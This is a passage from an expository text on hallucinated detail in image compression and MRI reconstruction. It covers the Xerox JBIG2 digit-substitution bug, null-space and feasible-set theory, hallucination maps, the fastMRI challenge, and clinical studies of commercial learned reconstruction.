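Under the theory, a decoder's output can stay realistic even at zero bits. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, tested whether this holds for real codecs. They retrained five generative codecs for file sizes below their usual ranges and ran them on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. The codecs lost realism as well as accuracy. Objects became deformed or vanished, and scenes stopped making sense, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic collapse. They attribute it partly to the way many codecs are trained to reduce errors in pixels or textures, which at very low bitrates increasingly conflicts with preserving what the picture shows.

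Their own codec, RAE-CoD, instead compresses features from a network trained to recognise image content. It can produce an image from as few as 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 different messages, while the uncompressed photograph takes about 1.6 million bits. An AI model graded the results out of 100. With fewer bits, the scores stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 for how recognisable the content was and between 69.2 and 70.7 for how natural it looked, but the score for agreement with the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2.

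Zhang and colleagues call this the desired behaviour, and it may be for decorative pictures. For evidence it is worse than collapse, because a deformed object shows the viewer that the file held too little information. RAE-CoD's pictures look about equally good whether or not they match the original.

At 16 bits, the message specifies little more than the general type of scene, and the decoder's random numbers can change which object appears. The content became more stable when the encoder used about four more bits to choose among random starting points. This is an application of Theis and Wagner's shared list.

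### The Xerox scanners

Codecs could invent plausible content long before they contained neural networks. In July 2013 a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office scanner and copier. The printout gave one room's area as about 22 square metres and that of a clearly larger room next to it as 14. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel describes finding that one machine made the same mistakes every time and another made different ones on each run. TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* reports that one scan of the plan showed two rooms of 17.42 square metres and one of 21.11, while the next showed two of 14.13 and one of 17.42. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, and someone noticed only because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

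Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the machines were storing pictures of the pages. The fault lay in how they compressed those pictures with JBIG2, a 2001 format for black-and-white images. *Overview of JBIG*, from JPEG, the committee behind the standard, credits the format's very small files partly to "pattern matching and substitution". An encoder using this technique cuts the page into small pieces, many of them single characters, and groups the ones that look alike. It stores one piece from each group and uses it in place of the others. If the matching is too loose, a 6 ends up in a group of 8s and the file shows an 8 in its place. The false 8 is sharp and in the right typeface because it is a real 8 from elsewhere on the page.

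Engineers had known about this danger for years. *Text Image Compression Using Soft Pattern Matching* (Howard, 1997) presented a method that reuses earlier characters without risking substitution errors. As Kriesel explains, soft matching also stores the differences between the reused piece and the original, so the decoder can correct them. Xerox's machines seem to have left out this step.

The machines had three quality settings, of which "normal" made the smallest files. When Kriesel contacted Xerox on 25 July, its support staff had never heard of the problem. He published his findings about a week later. On 6 August Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, pointed out that the machines' web interface displayed a warning about "character substitution errors" next to the "normal" setting. Tse recommended the factory default, "higher". The next day Dastin, writing for Xerox in *Update on Scanning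 Issue*, promised that customers who used the defaults would not see the problem.

That was wrong. On 9 August Kriesel reported false digits from a WorkCentre 7545 on the "higher" setting at 300 dots per inch. Two days later, Kriesel's *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reported that the same test had produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes on the three settings, all with false digits. Dastin then admitted that a software bug allowed substitutions even on the highest setting. Kriesel said the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

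Xerox (2013) said that substitutions were unlikely in normal office documents and occurred in "stress documents", with small type, stray pixels or repeated scanning. Kriesel objected that the machines had also changed small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. The bug did not affect photocopying, printing or traditional faxing. Scans saved as TIFFs were also safe because they did not use JBIG2.

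Xerox released patches in stages from 22 August to 10 October. According to Kriesel's *Xerox patch pretested*, the patch removed pattern matching from every setting. Files became slightly larger, and digits still looked poor at low quality, but each digit came from the right place on the page. In *LL-Patch Update* (2013), Xerox told customers that it would no longer offer extremely small files. One customer reported that the patch had reduced the errors but not eliminated them. In a comment under Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013), an employee who had met with the customer replied that test scans on the patched machine showed no substitutions.

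The patch could not repair old files, because they hold no record of what a reused piece had replaced. Kriesel writes in *Conference call with Xerox* that he told Tse nobody could disprove a claim that a given JBIG2 scan was wrong, and that Tse agreed, saying "it's a probablistic thing". In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the technique for legally significant scans. The rule, as given in the PDF Association's *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally significant content*, also forbids soft pattern matching, even though that method can store corrections.

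The false digits meet the FDA staff's definition of a hallucination, and they count against Tivnan and colleagues' view that hallucination requires a machine-learning model. Another setting on the affected machines made some characters unreadable. Kriesel argues in *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* that this was the safer failure, because users who see a smudge scan the page again.

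Dastin defended the small files as useful for browsing large collections of low-quality images, or for sending scans from places with slow connections, where a substituted character would not matter. Inventing detail is reasonable for those uses. But Xerox allowed it in a setting called "normal", and later readers could not tell from the finished file which setting had produced it.

### What an encoder can check

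Kriesel's TIFF scans of the construction plan showed the correct room sizes, so the scanner's sensor had read them properly. The encoder changed them afterwards, while the machine still had the correct image. The machine could have decoded its own file, compared the result with that image and stored a correction wherever a character differed. An MRI scanner that skips measurements to save time has no correct image to compare its result with.

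A codec can therefore be held to stricter limits on invented detail than a fast medical scan. Its designers can let the decoder invent grass but require it to reproduce text exactly. In a comment on Dastin's post, Kurt Pfeifle proposed that scanners detect small type and switch to lossless compression, whatever the user has selected. An encoder could treat faces similarly, by comparing the decoded face with the original and using more bits if they differ.

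Such a check has to detect small differences, since a 6 and an 8 share most of their pixels. The encoder also has to reproduce exactly what the decoder will show. If the decoder draws its own random numbers, the encoder can test typical outputs but not the one the recipient will see. A shared seed solves this, and ordinary computer-generated random numbers are good enough.

Protecting detail also takes bits, and a 16-bit file is too small to protect a face. The check is possible only while the original exists. Anyone who scanned a contract on an affected machine and then shredded the paper has nothing to compare the scan with, like a radiologist with an undersampled scan.

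## Which false details the measurements can rule out

An encoder can compare its output with the original, but software that reconstructs a scan can compare its output only with the measurements. That comparison can reveal only some false details. It can detect the part of an error that changes the measurements the reconstruction predicts, but not the part in the null space, which has no effect on them.

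Suppose the instrument that records only the sum of two pixels reads 10. The true image is (2, 8), and a program returns (9, 3).

| | Whole image | Part that the sum determines | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True image | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (−3, 3) |
| Output | (9, 3) | (6, 6) | (3, −3) |
| Error | (7, −5) | (1, 1) | (6, −6) |

The output adds up to 12, but the reading is 10, so the output is too bright by an average of 1 per pixel. Subtracting (1, 1) gives (8, 2), which matches the reading exactly. The null-space error of (6, −6) remains, and it made up 72 of the original 74 units of squared error.

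### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues turn this split into two error maps. Their procedure, with the two-pixel figures, is:

1. Work out what the data support without any prior. This calculation, the pseudoinverse, sets the null-space part to zero. A reading of 10 gives (5, 5).
2. Pass the reconstruction through the forward model and apply the pseudoinverse to the result. The output (9, 3) becomes (6, 6).
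3. Find the null-space parts of the reconstruction and the true image by subtracting from each the part that the measurements determine. This gives (3, −3) and (−3, 3).
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from that of step 2. The difference, (1, 1), is the measurement-space hallucination map.
5. Subtract the true null-space part from the reconstructed one. The difference, (6, −6), is the null-space hallucination map.
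6. Filter the null-space map to keep only features that matter for the task, such as connected shapes that could resemble a lesion.

Step 5 sets the map to zero wherever the reconstruction's null-space part is zero. The prior-free answer (5, 5) therefore counts as free of hallucinations, even though each of its pixels is wrong by 3.

When the measurements are noisy, the procedure also has to separate patterns that the data determine reliably from those that barely affect the data. The singular value decomposition breaks the forward model into independent patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly it affects the data. For the earlier instrument with a weak second reading of the difference between the pixels, the singular values are 1.41 for the sum and 0.014 for the difference, so an error of 0.1 in the second reading would shift the estimate of each pixel by 5.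 The user has to choose the singular value below which a pattern counts as part of the null space.

For large images the decomposition may take too much computation, although Bhadra and colleagues list faster approximations. The decomposition also requires the system matrix, which is the forward model written as a grid of numbers. Kc and colleagues object that developers often don't have this matrix or the scanner details needed to build one. They add that the filter in step 6 needs its own threshold, and a threshold that suits one restoration problem may fail on another. In their test, Bhadra and colleagues kept the top 5% of values in the processed map and discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels.

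A bigger limitation is that the null-space map requires the true image. The measurement-space map doesn't, but software can correct the errors it shows by enforcing data consistency. The maps are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods on test scans where the true image is known.

Bhadra and colleagues made such a comparison with simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the k-space lines. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 images of adult brains. In the regions that the filtered maps marked as hallucinated, the U-Net's reconstructions of new adult scans had a median similarity to the truth of 0.84, where 1 means identical. Two methods that used no training images scored 0.71 and 0.73. On scans of children who had epilepsy surgery, made on different scanners, the U-Net scored 0.75 and the other two scored 0.73 and 0.76. In one of these scans, the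 U-Net also added false structures that the other methods did not.

### Recovering a faint detail can mean inventing it elsewhere

A better prior would help with the children's scans, but no program can tell apart two images that give the same data. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, work out the consequences. ("Kernel" is another name for the null space.) Let x be a scan without a certain detail and x + d the same scan with it. If d lies in the null space, then

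A(x + d) = Ax

and the program receives identical data in both cases. If a program that always gives the same answer for the same data correctly draws the detail for a patient who has it, it also draws it for a patient who doesn't. The same problem arises approximately when the detail changes the data by less than the noise and the program still recovers it reliably.

To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image with added drawings of Mickey Mouse and a thumb. The simulated scanner recorded 20% of the spatial frequencies. The network accurately recovered the image with both drawings. When the researchers removed Mickey Mouse from the true image, the network drew it anyway, but it did not draw the thumb when that was missing. The theorem accounts for the difference because it applies only to details that barely register in the measurements, which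 was true of Mickey Mouse but not of the thumb.

Whether such a guess is a mistake depends on which images can occur. If (9, 1) were the only possible image with a sum of 10, a program that always returned it would always be right. But a finite training set cannot show that (2, 8) never occurs. Gottschling and colleagues prove that for any program with small errors on its training images, infinitely many larger collections include those images and cause the program to hallucinate with high probability. They also prove that an algorithm with information about the whole collection can compute a network that does not hallucinate on it. Hospitals lack that information, because no archive contains every anatomy and disease.

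### Accuracy against stability

A program can try to recover a detail that leaves only a weak trace in the data, but it then magnifies noise too. In the two-pixel case with the weak second reading, (9, 1) and (2, 8) are 9.9 apart, but their data are only 0.14 apart. A program that recovers both exactly has to magnify that difference about 71 times, so a noise error of 0.1 could move its output by about 7.

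The general rule follows from the triangle inequality. If a program's error is at most δ on each of two images x and x′, then

sensitivity ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2δ) / ‖A(x − x′)‖

where sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant introduced earlier. Allowing an error of 2 on both images lowers the minimum sensitivity from 71 to 42. A program that always returns the midpoint, (5.5, 4.5), is perfectly stable but has an error of 4.95 on each.

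In the theorem described earlier, Ohayon and colleagues derive instability from the demand for realistic output. In *The Troublesome Kernel* (final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025), Gottschling and colleagues derive it from accuracy alone, so their result also applies to classical methods. They warn in the abstract that standard training may encourage hallucinations and instabilities, and that neither is a rare event. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) take "not rare" to mean only that the probability is above zero, which does not indicate how often a hospital would see a hallucination.

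Researchers disagree about how unstable trained networks are in experiments. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction* that almost invisible changes to the measurements could greatly change a network's output. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) replied in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks* that standard networks withstood both random noise and deliberately chosen changes. They recommended adding noise during training.

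Buğday and colleagues side with the critics of neural networks. They used optimisation to change each measurement by at most a millionth of a unit, trying to make two MRI networks draw a short white line in the middle of knee and brain scans. For brain scans, simple images made without a network from the original and altered data matched at about 60 decibels or better. Each network's outputs from the two sets of data matched less closely, at 26.0 decibels for a U-Net and 41.7 for VarNet, which has the forward model built in. Standard image-quality scores could not reliably separate altered reconstructions from sound ones.

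Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone could easily cause hallucinations, but their experiment doesn't show this, because they calculated each change to produce a particular error and random noise would rarely take that form. They also accept that the added details may not always be easy to see, and that researchers have reached no consensus on robustness.

Genzel and colleagues' finding is compatible with the theorem. A network can be stable by ignoring weak traces, and training with noise encourages this. But a network that ignores the trace of a real lesion may return a healthy image for every patient whose data look similar. Stability doesn't prevent this error, because it protects against sudden changes in the output and the false image is the same each time.

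### How large a false detail can be

The theorems so far show that false details can occur, but not how large they can be for a particular scan. Iagaru and colleagues, whose team includes Gottschling and Hansen from the earlier work, define a quantity that measures this. They start with a model set, the collection of all images that count as realistic. The feasible set for a measurement y is

F_y = {x in the model set : ‖y − f(x)‖ < ε}

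where f is the forward model without noise and ε is the limit on the noise. In words, it contains every realistic image that could have produced the data. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

Suppose (9, 1) and (2, 8) are the only realistic images that fit a reading of 10. The diameter of this feasible set is the distance between them, 9.9. Any output is at least 4.95 from one of them, so half the diameter is the lowest worst-case error any program can achieve. If the output is realistic and fits the data, it belongs to the feasible set, so its error can't exceed the full diameter. These bounds don't depend on probabilities, so a one-in-a-million lesion widens the feasible set as much as a common one. A statistical confidence set would reflect how likely each lesion is.

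Iagaru and colleagues say that a program transfers a false detail d to an image x if, for a given set of noise values, its outputs stay close to x + d and far from x, and at least one output is exactly x + d. For a program with realistic, data-consistent outputs, and with "close" meaning at most half the size of d, they prove that this happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- For at least one of the corresponding noise values, the program reconstructs x + d perfectly when x + d is the true image.
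- For all of them, its error on x + d stays within the chosen limit.

"Corresponding" means that the noise makes up for the small difference between the two images' measurements, so the program receives the same data in both cases. Its accuracy on x + d therefore causes it to invent the detail for x.

These conditions allow an analyst to test the program without the true image. The analyst can treat a reconstruction as the truth, simulate its measurements with different noise and run the program again. Suppose the program keeps returning the same image, and another realistic image also fits the original data. The program would then be wrong if that other image were the truth. The test cannot determine which image is the truth.

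Iagaru and colleagues also prove that whenever a feasible set contains more than one image, a program that gives a single realistic, data-consistent answer must transfer a false detail when reconstructing at least one of them. The same is true of a program whose realistic answer barely changes with noise, so they argue that training with noise does not protect against hallucination. The remedy is to shrink the feasible set by measuring more, reducing the noise or justifying a narrower model set.

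### Estimating the feasible set from examples

Nobody has a complete list of realistic images, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate feasible sets from a collection of examples. Their first algorithm simulates the measurements of every example, records which examples fit each measurement to within the noise, and calculates the distances between examples that fit the same measurement. Their second algorithm finds the largest of these distances for each measurement. Someone can then look at the two examples that are farthest apart and judge whether the difference matters.

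The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the number of examples grows, if sampling can reach every part of the model set. Half the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper limit. A rare tumour missing from the examples could make the true diameter much larger than the estimate. If no example fits the data, the method produces no estimate.

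Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three networks to restore them, one without noise and two with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images and inspected each network's first 100 test results.

The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, even on digits absent from its training data. No two MNIST images shrink to the same small image, so the kernel size was zero. But the closest small images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 could make some of them indistinguishable. The network trained at that noise level produced some false digits, and the one trained at 0.6 produced more and worse ones. All outputs from both of these networks passed the data-consistency check.

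One network turned a 4 into a 9. Iagaru and colleagues shrank the false 9 and added noise in 50 different ways, and the network returned a 9 for every noisy version. Running the network again would therefore have falsely reassured a user. The error probably arose in part because the network had been trained on 9s but no 4s.

The search also worked for satellite images that a program sharpened from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. Iagaru and colleagues had only 179 image pairs, so they cut them into more than 160,000 small patches, many of which looked nearly identical at low resolution. They could do this because each low-resolution pixel depends only on a small area of the ground. An MRI scan cannot be cut up this way, because each k-space value depends on the whole slice. Among more than 16,500 MRI brain slices, even the closest pairs had measurements that differed by more than noise.

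### A pasted cyst and a pasted mass

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues therefore built alternative images by hand. They simulated an eightfold acceleration with a single receiver coil and used a U-Net trained on fastMRI, a public collection of scans. The procedure was:

1. Choose a detail from another scan and a place for it in the scan under examination.
2. Calculate the change that would put the detail there.
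3. Remove every part of that change that the measurements would record, leaving only its null-space part.
4. Add what remains to the scan and blend the edges.

The altered scan fits the original measurements almost exactly, because blending leaves only a small mismatch. If the detail still looks real, the measurements cannot rule it out. If step 3 has badly distorted the detail, a program whose output fits the measurements could not have added or removed the whole detail.

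A pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in a small gland near the middle of the brain, still looked much like the original after step 3, but the U-Net's reconstruction from the altered scan's measurements showed no cyst. If a patient had a cyst like this one, the network would erase it and the result would still match the data. Iagaru and colleagues also added or removed blood vessels, which made no visible difference to the reconstructions.

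An abnormal mass, by contrast, changed considerably in step 3 because much of its appearance depended on frequencies that the scanner had recorded. A program could not add or remove the original mass without contradicting the data. Iagaru and colleagues were unsure whether the distorted version still looked realistic. If it did, the measurements could not rule it out either.

The satellite images gave a similar result. The measurements were not enough to tell whether some buildings were in good condition, but an attempt to remove a group of houses only blurred them. A data-consistent program therefore had to show something similar to the houses there.

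The cyst experiment shows that this kind of error is possible, but not how often radiologists would miss such a cyst in practice. The pasted cyst lacked whatever trace a real cyst would leave in the recorded frequencies, and Iagaru and colleagues judged its realism themselves. A scanner with several coils would record more and might detect the cyst.

Iagaru and colleagues also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, between scans to create 2,000 pairs of images with similar measurements. They kept 1,686 pairs after excluding poor matches and inconsistent reconstructions. The U-Net's worst-case error usually exceeded half the distance between the two images but was of the same order of magnitude. Its output typically matched neither image. Some errors exceeded the full distance because two images poorly represent the whole feasible set.

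### The limits of a data-consistency check

A data-consistency check does give one firm guarantee. If noise never exceeds ε, the true image matches the measurements to within ε, and so does any output that passes. The simulated measurements of the two images can therefore differ by at most 2ε:

‖f(output) − f(truth)‖ ≤ 2ε

The check catches any false or missing detail that would change the measurements by more than 2ε. It may not catch one that would change them by less, and it can never catch one that lies entirely in the null space, however precise the instrument is.

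The guarantee depends on knowing the noise and the forward model. Real noise often has no hard limit, and Iagaru and colleagues found no established value of ε for accelerated MRI. If ε is too small, the check rejects correct images, and if it is too large, more false details pass. An error in the forward model can also make the check unreliable. In Bhadra and colleagues' simulation, unmodelled disturbances in the k-space data produced the same false structure in the output of all three reconstruction methods. A program that reproduced the faulty data perfectly would have passed the check.

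The 2ε limit and the rule that some error must reach half the kernel size apply whether or not the output looks realistic. The upper limit on the size of a hallucination holds only if the output is realistic. Without that assumption, the image (1000, −990) would be allowed, because it also adds up to 10 and so passes the check despite its enormous error. The proof that every single answer must transfer a false detail also assumes realism, so it doesn't cover a program that returns the unrealistic midpoint (5.5, 4.5), although that answer is wrong in both cases.

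Iagaru and colleagues know of no general method that guarantees an output is realistic. In their experiments they relied on inspecting images, which works for a handwritten digit but is harder for an unusual brain. An unfamiliar structure may be the model's mistake or a rare disease missing from the training examples. When both fit the data, only another measurement can tell them apart.

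## False and missing structures in learned MRI reconstruction

The pasted cyst showed that a network can erase a lesion without contradicting the data. Radiologists have also examined learned reconstructions of ordinary patients' scans, produced by research models and by software sold to hospitals. They found false vessels, false cartilage damage and abnormalities that had been made to look like normal anatomy. In other studies, readers raised fewer false alarms with newer learned software than with an older version.

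### How a reconstruction network works

Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, describe the design behind some of the best-performing networks. It starts from a classical method that improves an image by making small corrections over and over. An "unrolled" network makes a fixed number of corrections, and training determines part of each one:

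x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t Aᵀ(Ax_t − y) + CNN_t(x_t)

Here x_t is the image after t rounds and y is the recorded k-space data. The forward model A covers the coil sensitivities, the Fourier transform and the skipping of lines. Aᵀ converts a mismatch in k-space back into a change to the image (for MRI's complex numbers it is the conjugate transpose), and η_t sets the size of that change. CNN_t is a convolutional neural network, which processes an image with small learned filters. The steps are:

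1. Fill the skipped lines with zeros and convert the result into a first, aliased image.
2. Simulate a scan of the current image and compare it with the recorded lines.
3. Change the image to reduce the mismatch, and add the network's own correction, which should remove noise and aliasing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next network, and return the last image.

In the two-pixel example with a reading of 10, the first image is (10, 10), which adds up to 20. With η = 0.5, the data correction subtracts 5 from each pixel and gives (5, 5). Suppose the network then adds (4, −3), giving (9, 2), which adds up to 11. The next data correction subtracts 0.5 from each pixel. Every data correction changes both pixels equally, so the difference between them comes entirely from the network.

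To train such a network, developers take complete scans, delete some of the k-space lines and adjust the network until its outputs resemble the complete images. A formula called the loss scores the resemblance.

### Where false structures come from

Data corrections have no effect in the null space, so what appears there depends on the training examples, especially at high acceleration.

Rare anatomy has little influence on training because the loss sums errors over all examples. If a condition appears in 4 of 4,000 training scans, those scans carry about a thousandth of the weight. A scanner from another manufacturer can also produce data unlike anything in the training set.

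Some losses directly favour typical images. In 2018 Cohen, Luck and Honari studied networks that translate one type of brain MRI into another, using losses that reward translations for resembling the target images as a group. The translations could gain or lose tumours, depending on how many of the target images showed them. Such losses measure realism rather than accuracy for each patient. Reconstruction networks usually learn to match the same patient's complete scan, which should reduce this risk. But false structures also appeared in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, where the finalists trained their networks this way.

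### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge was a public competition to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete data. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report that eight groups made 19 submissions. The organisers released 6,405 brain scans for training and development, and gave the groups only part of the k-space data for another 894. Two tracks used scans from Siemens machines, as the training data did, one at fourfold acceleration and the other at eightfold. A third, the Transfer track, used scans from GE and Philips machines at fourfold acceleration.

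A computer ranked the entries by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and averages the results. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Six radiologists then compared the top three entries in each track with the complete scans. They saw six cases per track and ranked the entries by how well each showed the abnormality. The cases included tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery, and the abnormalities were subtler in the fourfold track than in the eightfold track.

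At fourfold acceleration, several radiologists saw little difference in how well the finalists' images showed the abnormalities. At eightfold, fine details disappeared, and several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable. Several said the same about the Transfer track images.

The radiologists also noticed false structures in all three tracks. In a fourfold scan, the Neurospin team's network added a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field. In an eightfold scan, the ATB team's network added a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edges of a mass. A Transfer entry from the ResoNNance team contained a false vessel or sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface.

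Some networks made an abnormality look like a normal sulcus or vessel. In at least one case, an artefact arose partway through a network and the later layers made it resemble a normal structure.

Neurospin used an unrolled network with 25 rounds of correction, and ATB used one with 10. Repeatedly comparing the image with the data did not prevent the false structures. We can't tell from the challenge how common they were, because the radiologists reported them while ranking 18 cases, and Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method for counting them in the rest.

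Some of the trouble in the Transfer track came from the way scanners store data. Siemens and Philips machines saved extra k-space samples along one direction, while GE machines removed them before saving. Without an adjustment for this difference, a network's SSIM could fall by 0.1 to 0.4. FLAIR, a common image type, also had a different contrast on GE machines. Most networks performed better on the Philips scans, which suggests that the effect of changing vendors can range from slight to severe enough to make a network useless. The GE failures could be easy to see, as in one finalist's images, which showed aliasing.

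### Why false structures barely lower the score

The images with false structures had high SSIM scores. Muckley and colleagues conclude that optimising for SSIM does not optimise against hallucinations. A small false structure barely lowers the score, largely because SSIM is averaged over the whole image. Suppose a false vessel measures 2 by 20 pixels in a 320-by-320 image, and SSIM uses 7-by-7-pixel windows. About 200 of the roughly 100,000 windows touch the vessel. Even if the score in all of them fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.002, and averaging over the other slices of the scan would reduce the drop further.

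Harmless differences can lower the score much more than a false structure does. One team set the air around the head to nearly zero, while the reference images contained noise there, and lost about 0.3 points, about 150 times the loss from the false vessel in this example.

Developers can still reasonably use SSIM to choose between networks. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank from the radiologists. AIRS Medical won all three tracks on both measures, with average SSIM scores of 0.964 at fourfold acceleration and 0.952 at eightfold. But a radiologist can't determine from a score of 0.96 whether a particular vessel exists.

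### Clearer prostate scans without better detection

Detecting disease is closer to a scan's purpose than resembling a reference image. In a study of 1,535 patients, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, therefore used a second AI model to search reconstructed images for likely cancers. They simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration, and produced images either by filling the missing lines with zeros or by also applying a U-Net. These are the results for the 306 patients they had reserved for testing:

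| | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scan | 1 | 1.58 |
| Fourfold, zeros only | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, with the network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, zeros only | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, with the network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

The detection score, where higher is better, summarises how many lesions the detector found as the permitted number of false alarms rose from 0.1 to 2.5 per patient.

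The rise in SSIM and the fall in detection were measured against different baselines, so they don't prove that the network improved the pictures but damaged the diagnosis. SSIM rose compared with the zero-filled images, while detection fell compared with the complete scans, which contain four or eight times as much data. Detection was slightly better with the network than with the zero-filled images, although the difference was not statistically significant at either acceleration. The network made the images look much more complete without clearly recovering the diagnostic information that the shorter scan had lost.

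The improved appearance could still mislead a doctor. At fourfold acceleration, the detector's patient-level sensitivity stayed at 84%, but its specificity fell from 75% to 54%. Out of 100 patients without a likely cancer, it would wrongly flag 46 instead of 25. In one reconstruction, the detector reported a false lesion because of a subtle break in brightness that was not in the complete scan. In another, it missed a lesion that it had found in the complete scan.

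Some of the lost performance may come from the detector rather than the images. The detector was trained only on complete scans, and van Lohuizen and colleagues deliberately did not retrain it because radiologists do not retrain for each new technique either. But a person may adapt to a new style of image more easily than a fixed program. When one radiologist reviewed 30 cases, agreement with the detector about which reconstructions had changed was low at fourfold acceleration (kappa 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderate at eightfold (0.4).

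The reconstruction network was also simpler than the challenge finalists. It worked on finished images, had no data-consistency steps and received simulated k-space data instead of raw data from several coils. Its results are a reason not to judge networks by how their images look, but they don't provide an estimate of the error rate of a hospital's scanner.

### New artefacts from a commercial product

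Deep Resolve Boost is an FDA-cleared commercial product. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* page describes it as software that turns raw scanner data into an image, with three levels of noise removal. The page advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes.

In *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (*American Journal of Neuroradiology*, 2026), Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated scans made with the product against standard ones. Iagaru and colleagues quote the study's main figures. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it was as good as or better than the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images in an MRI examination, each with its own contrast). Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.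 The accelerated scans also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

These findings are compatible because less noise can raise an image's overall quality rating even if a false feature appears in one part of it. In two patients, the accelerated images were slightly better overall but had new bright areas in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesions there.

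Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare in MRI, but the 84.8% figure does not fully support that claim. It is the share of sequences, not patients, that had new artefacts, and an artefact that a radiologist recognises as a machine fault is not a hallucination under the FDA staff's definition. The share of sequences with false signs of disease could be far smaller.

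*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024), a case report, describes a convincing error of this kind in a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. A conventional scan lasting 3 minutes and 3 seconds showed an intact joint. An accelerated scan with Deep Resolve Boost took a minute less and showed cartilage separating from the bone and a more diffuse cartilage defect. The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive images, so checking adjacent slices would have seemed to confirm it.

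Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional scan as the truth and report no surgery or other test that confirmed it. Besides using a different reconstruction, the accelerated scan skipped more lines, had a finer resolution and measured the signal once instead of averaging two measurements. The false damage is a good reason to test the product further, but a single case doesn't show how often it occurs or which of these differences caused it.

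*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compares two reconstructions of the same breast MRI data, which avoids the problem of differing scans. Deep Resolve Boost and a companion sharpening program reduced noise and made structures stand out more to readers than conventional reconstruction did. The study assessed image quality but did not test whether readers found more disease.

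### Studies in which readers did better

*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) lists greater comfort, shorter waiting lists and fewer movement artefacts as benefits of faster scanning. Studies that simulate a short scan by deleting lines from a long one, as in the fastMRI challenge, miss these benefits because the patient has already lain still for the full time.

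The amount of acceleration also matters. Before the 2020 challenge, Recht and colleagues tested a learned method on knee scans at fourfold acceleration, and Muckley and colleagues cite the result as validation that doctors could use the method's images interchangeably with conventional ones. In routine examinations of the head, neck and spine, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* found that raters had no significant preference between learned and conventional images when judging artefacts. Vertical bands appeared only in the learned images, but there was no clear case in which they or anything else hid disease.

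Two studies at the University of Tokyo measured detection directly, using commercial software from Canon. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, examined scans of 47 patients with a total of 117 brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, examined 69 patients with 46 microbleeds, tiny traces of bleeding in the brain. In both studies, three readers looked for lesions without knowing which software had produced the images:

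| | False alarms, older software | False alarms, newer software | Lesions found, older software | Lesions found, newer software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases, reader 1 | 95 | 72 | 81% | 79% |
| Metastases, reader 2 | 166 | 133 | 87% | 92% |
| Metastases, reader 3 | 71 | 39 | 65% | 69% |
| Microbleeds, reader 1 | 45 | 39 | 48% | 52% |
| Microbleeds, reader 2 | 23 | 18 | 41% | 46% |
| Microbleeds, reader 3 | 20 | 9 | 41% | 43% |

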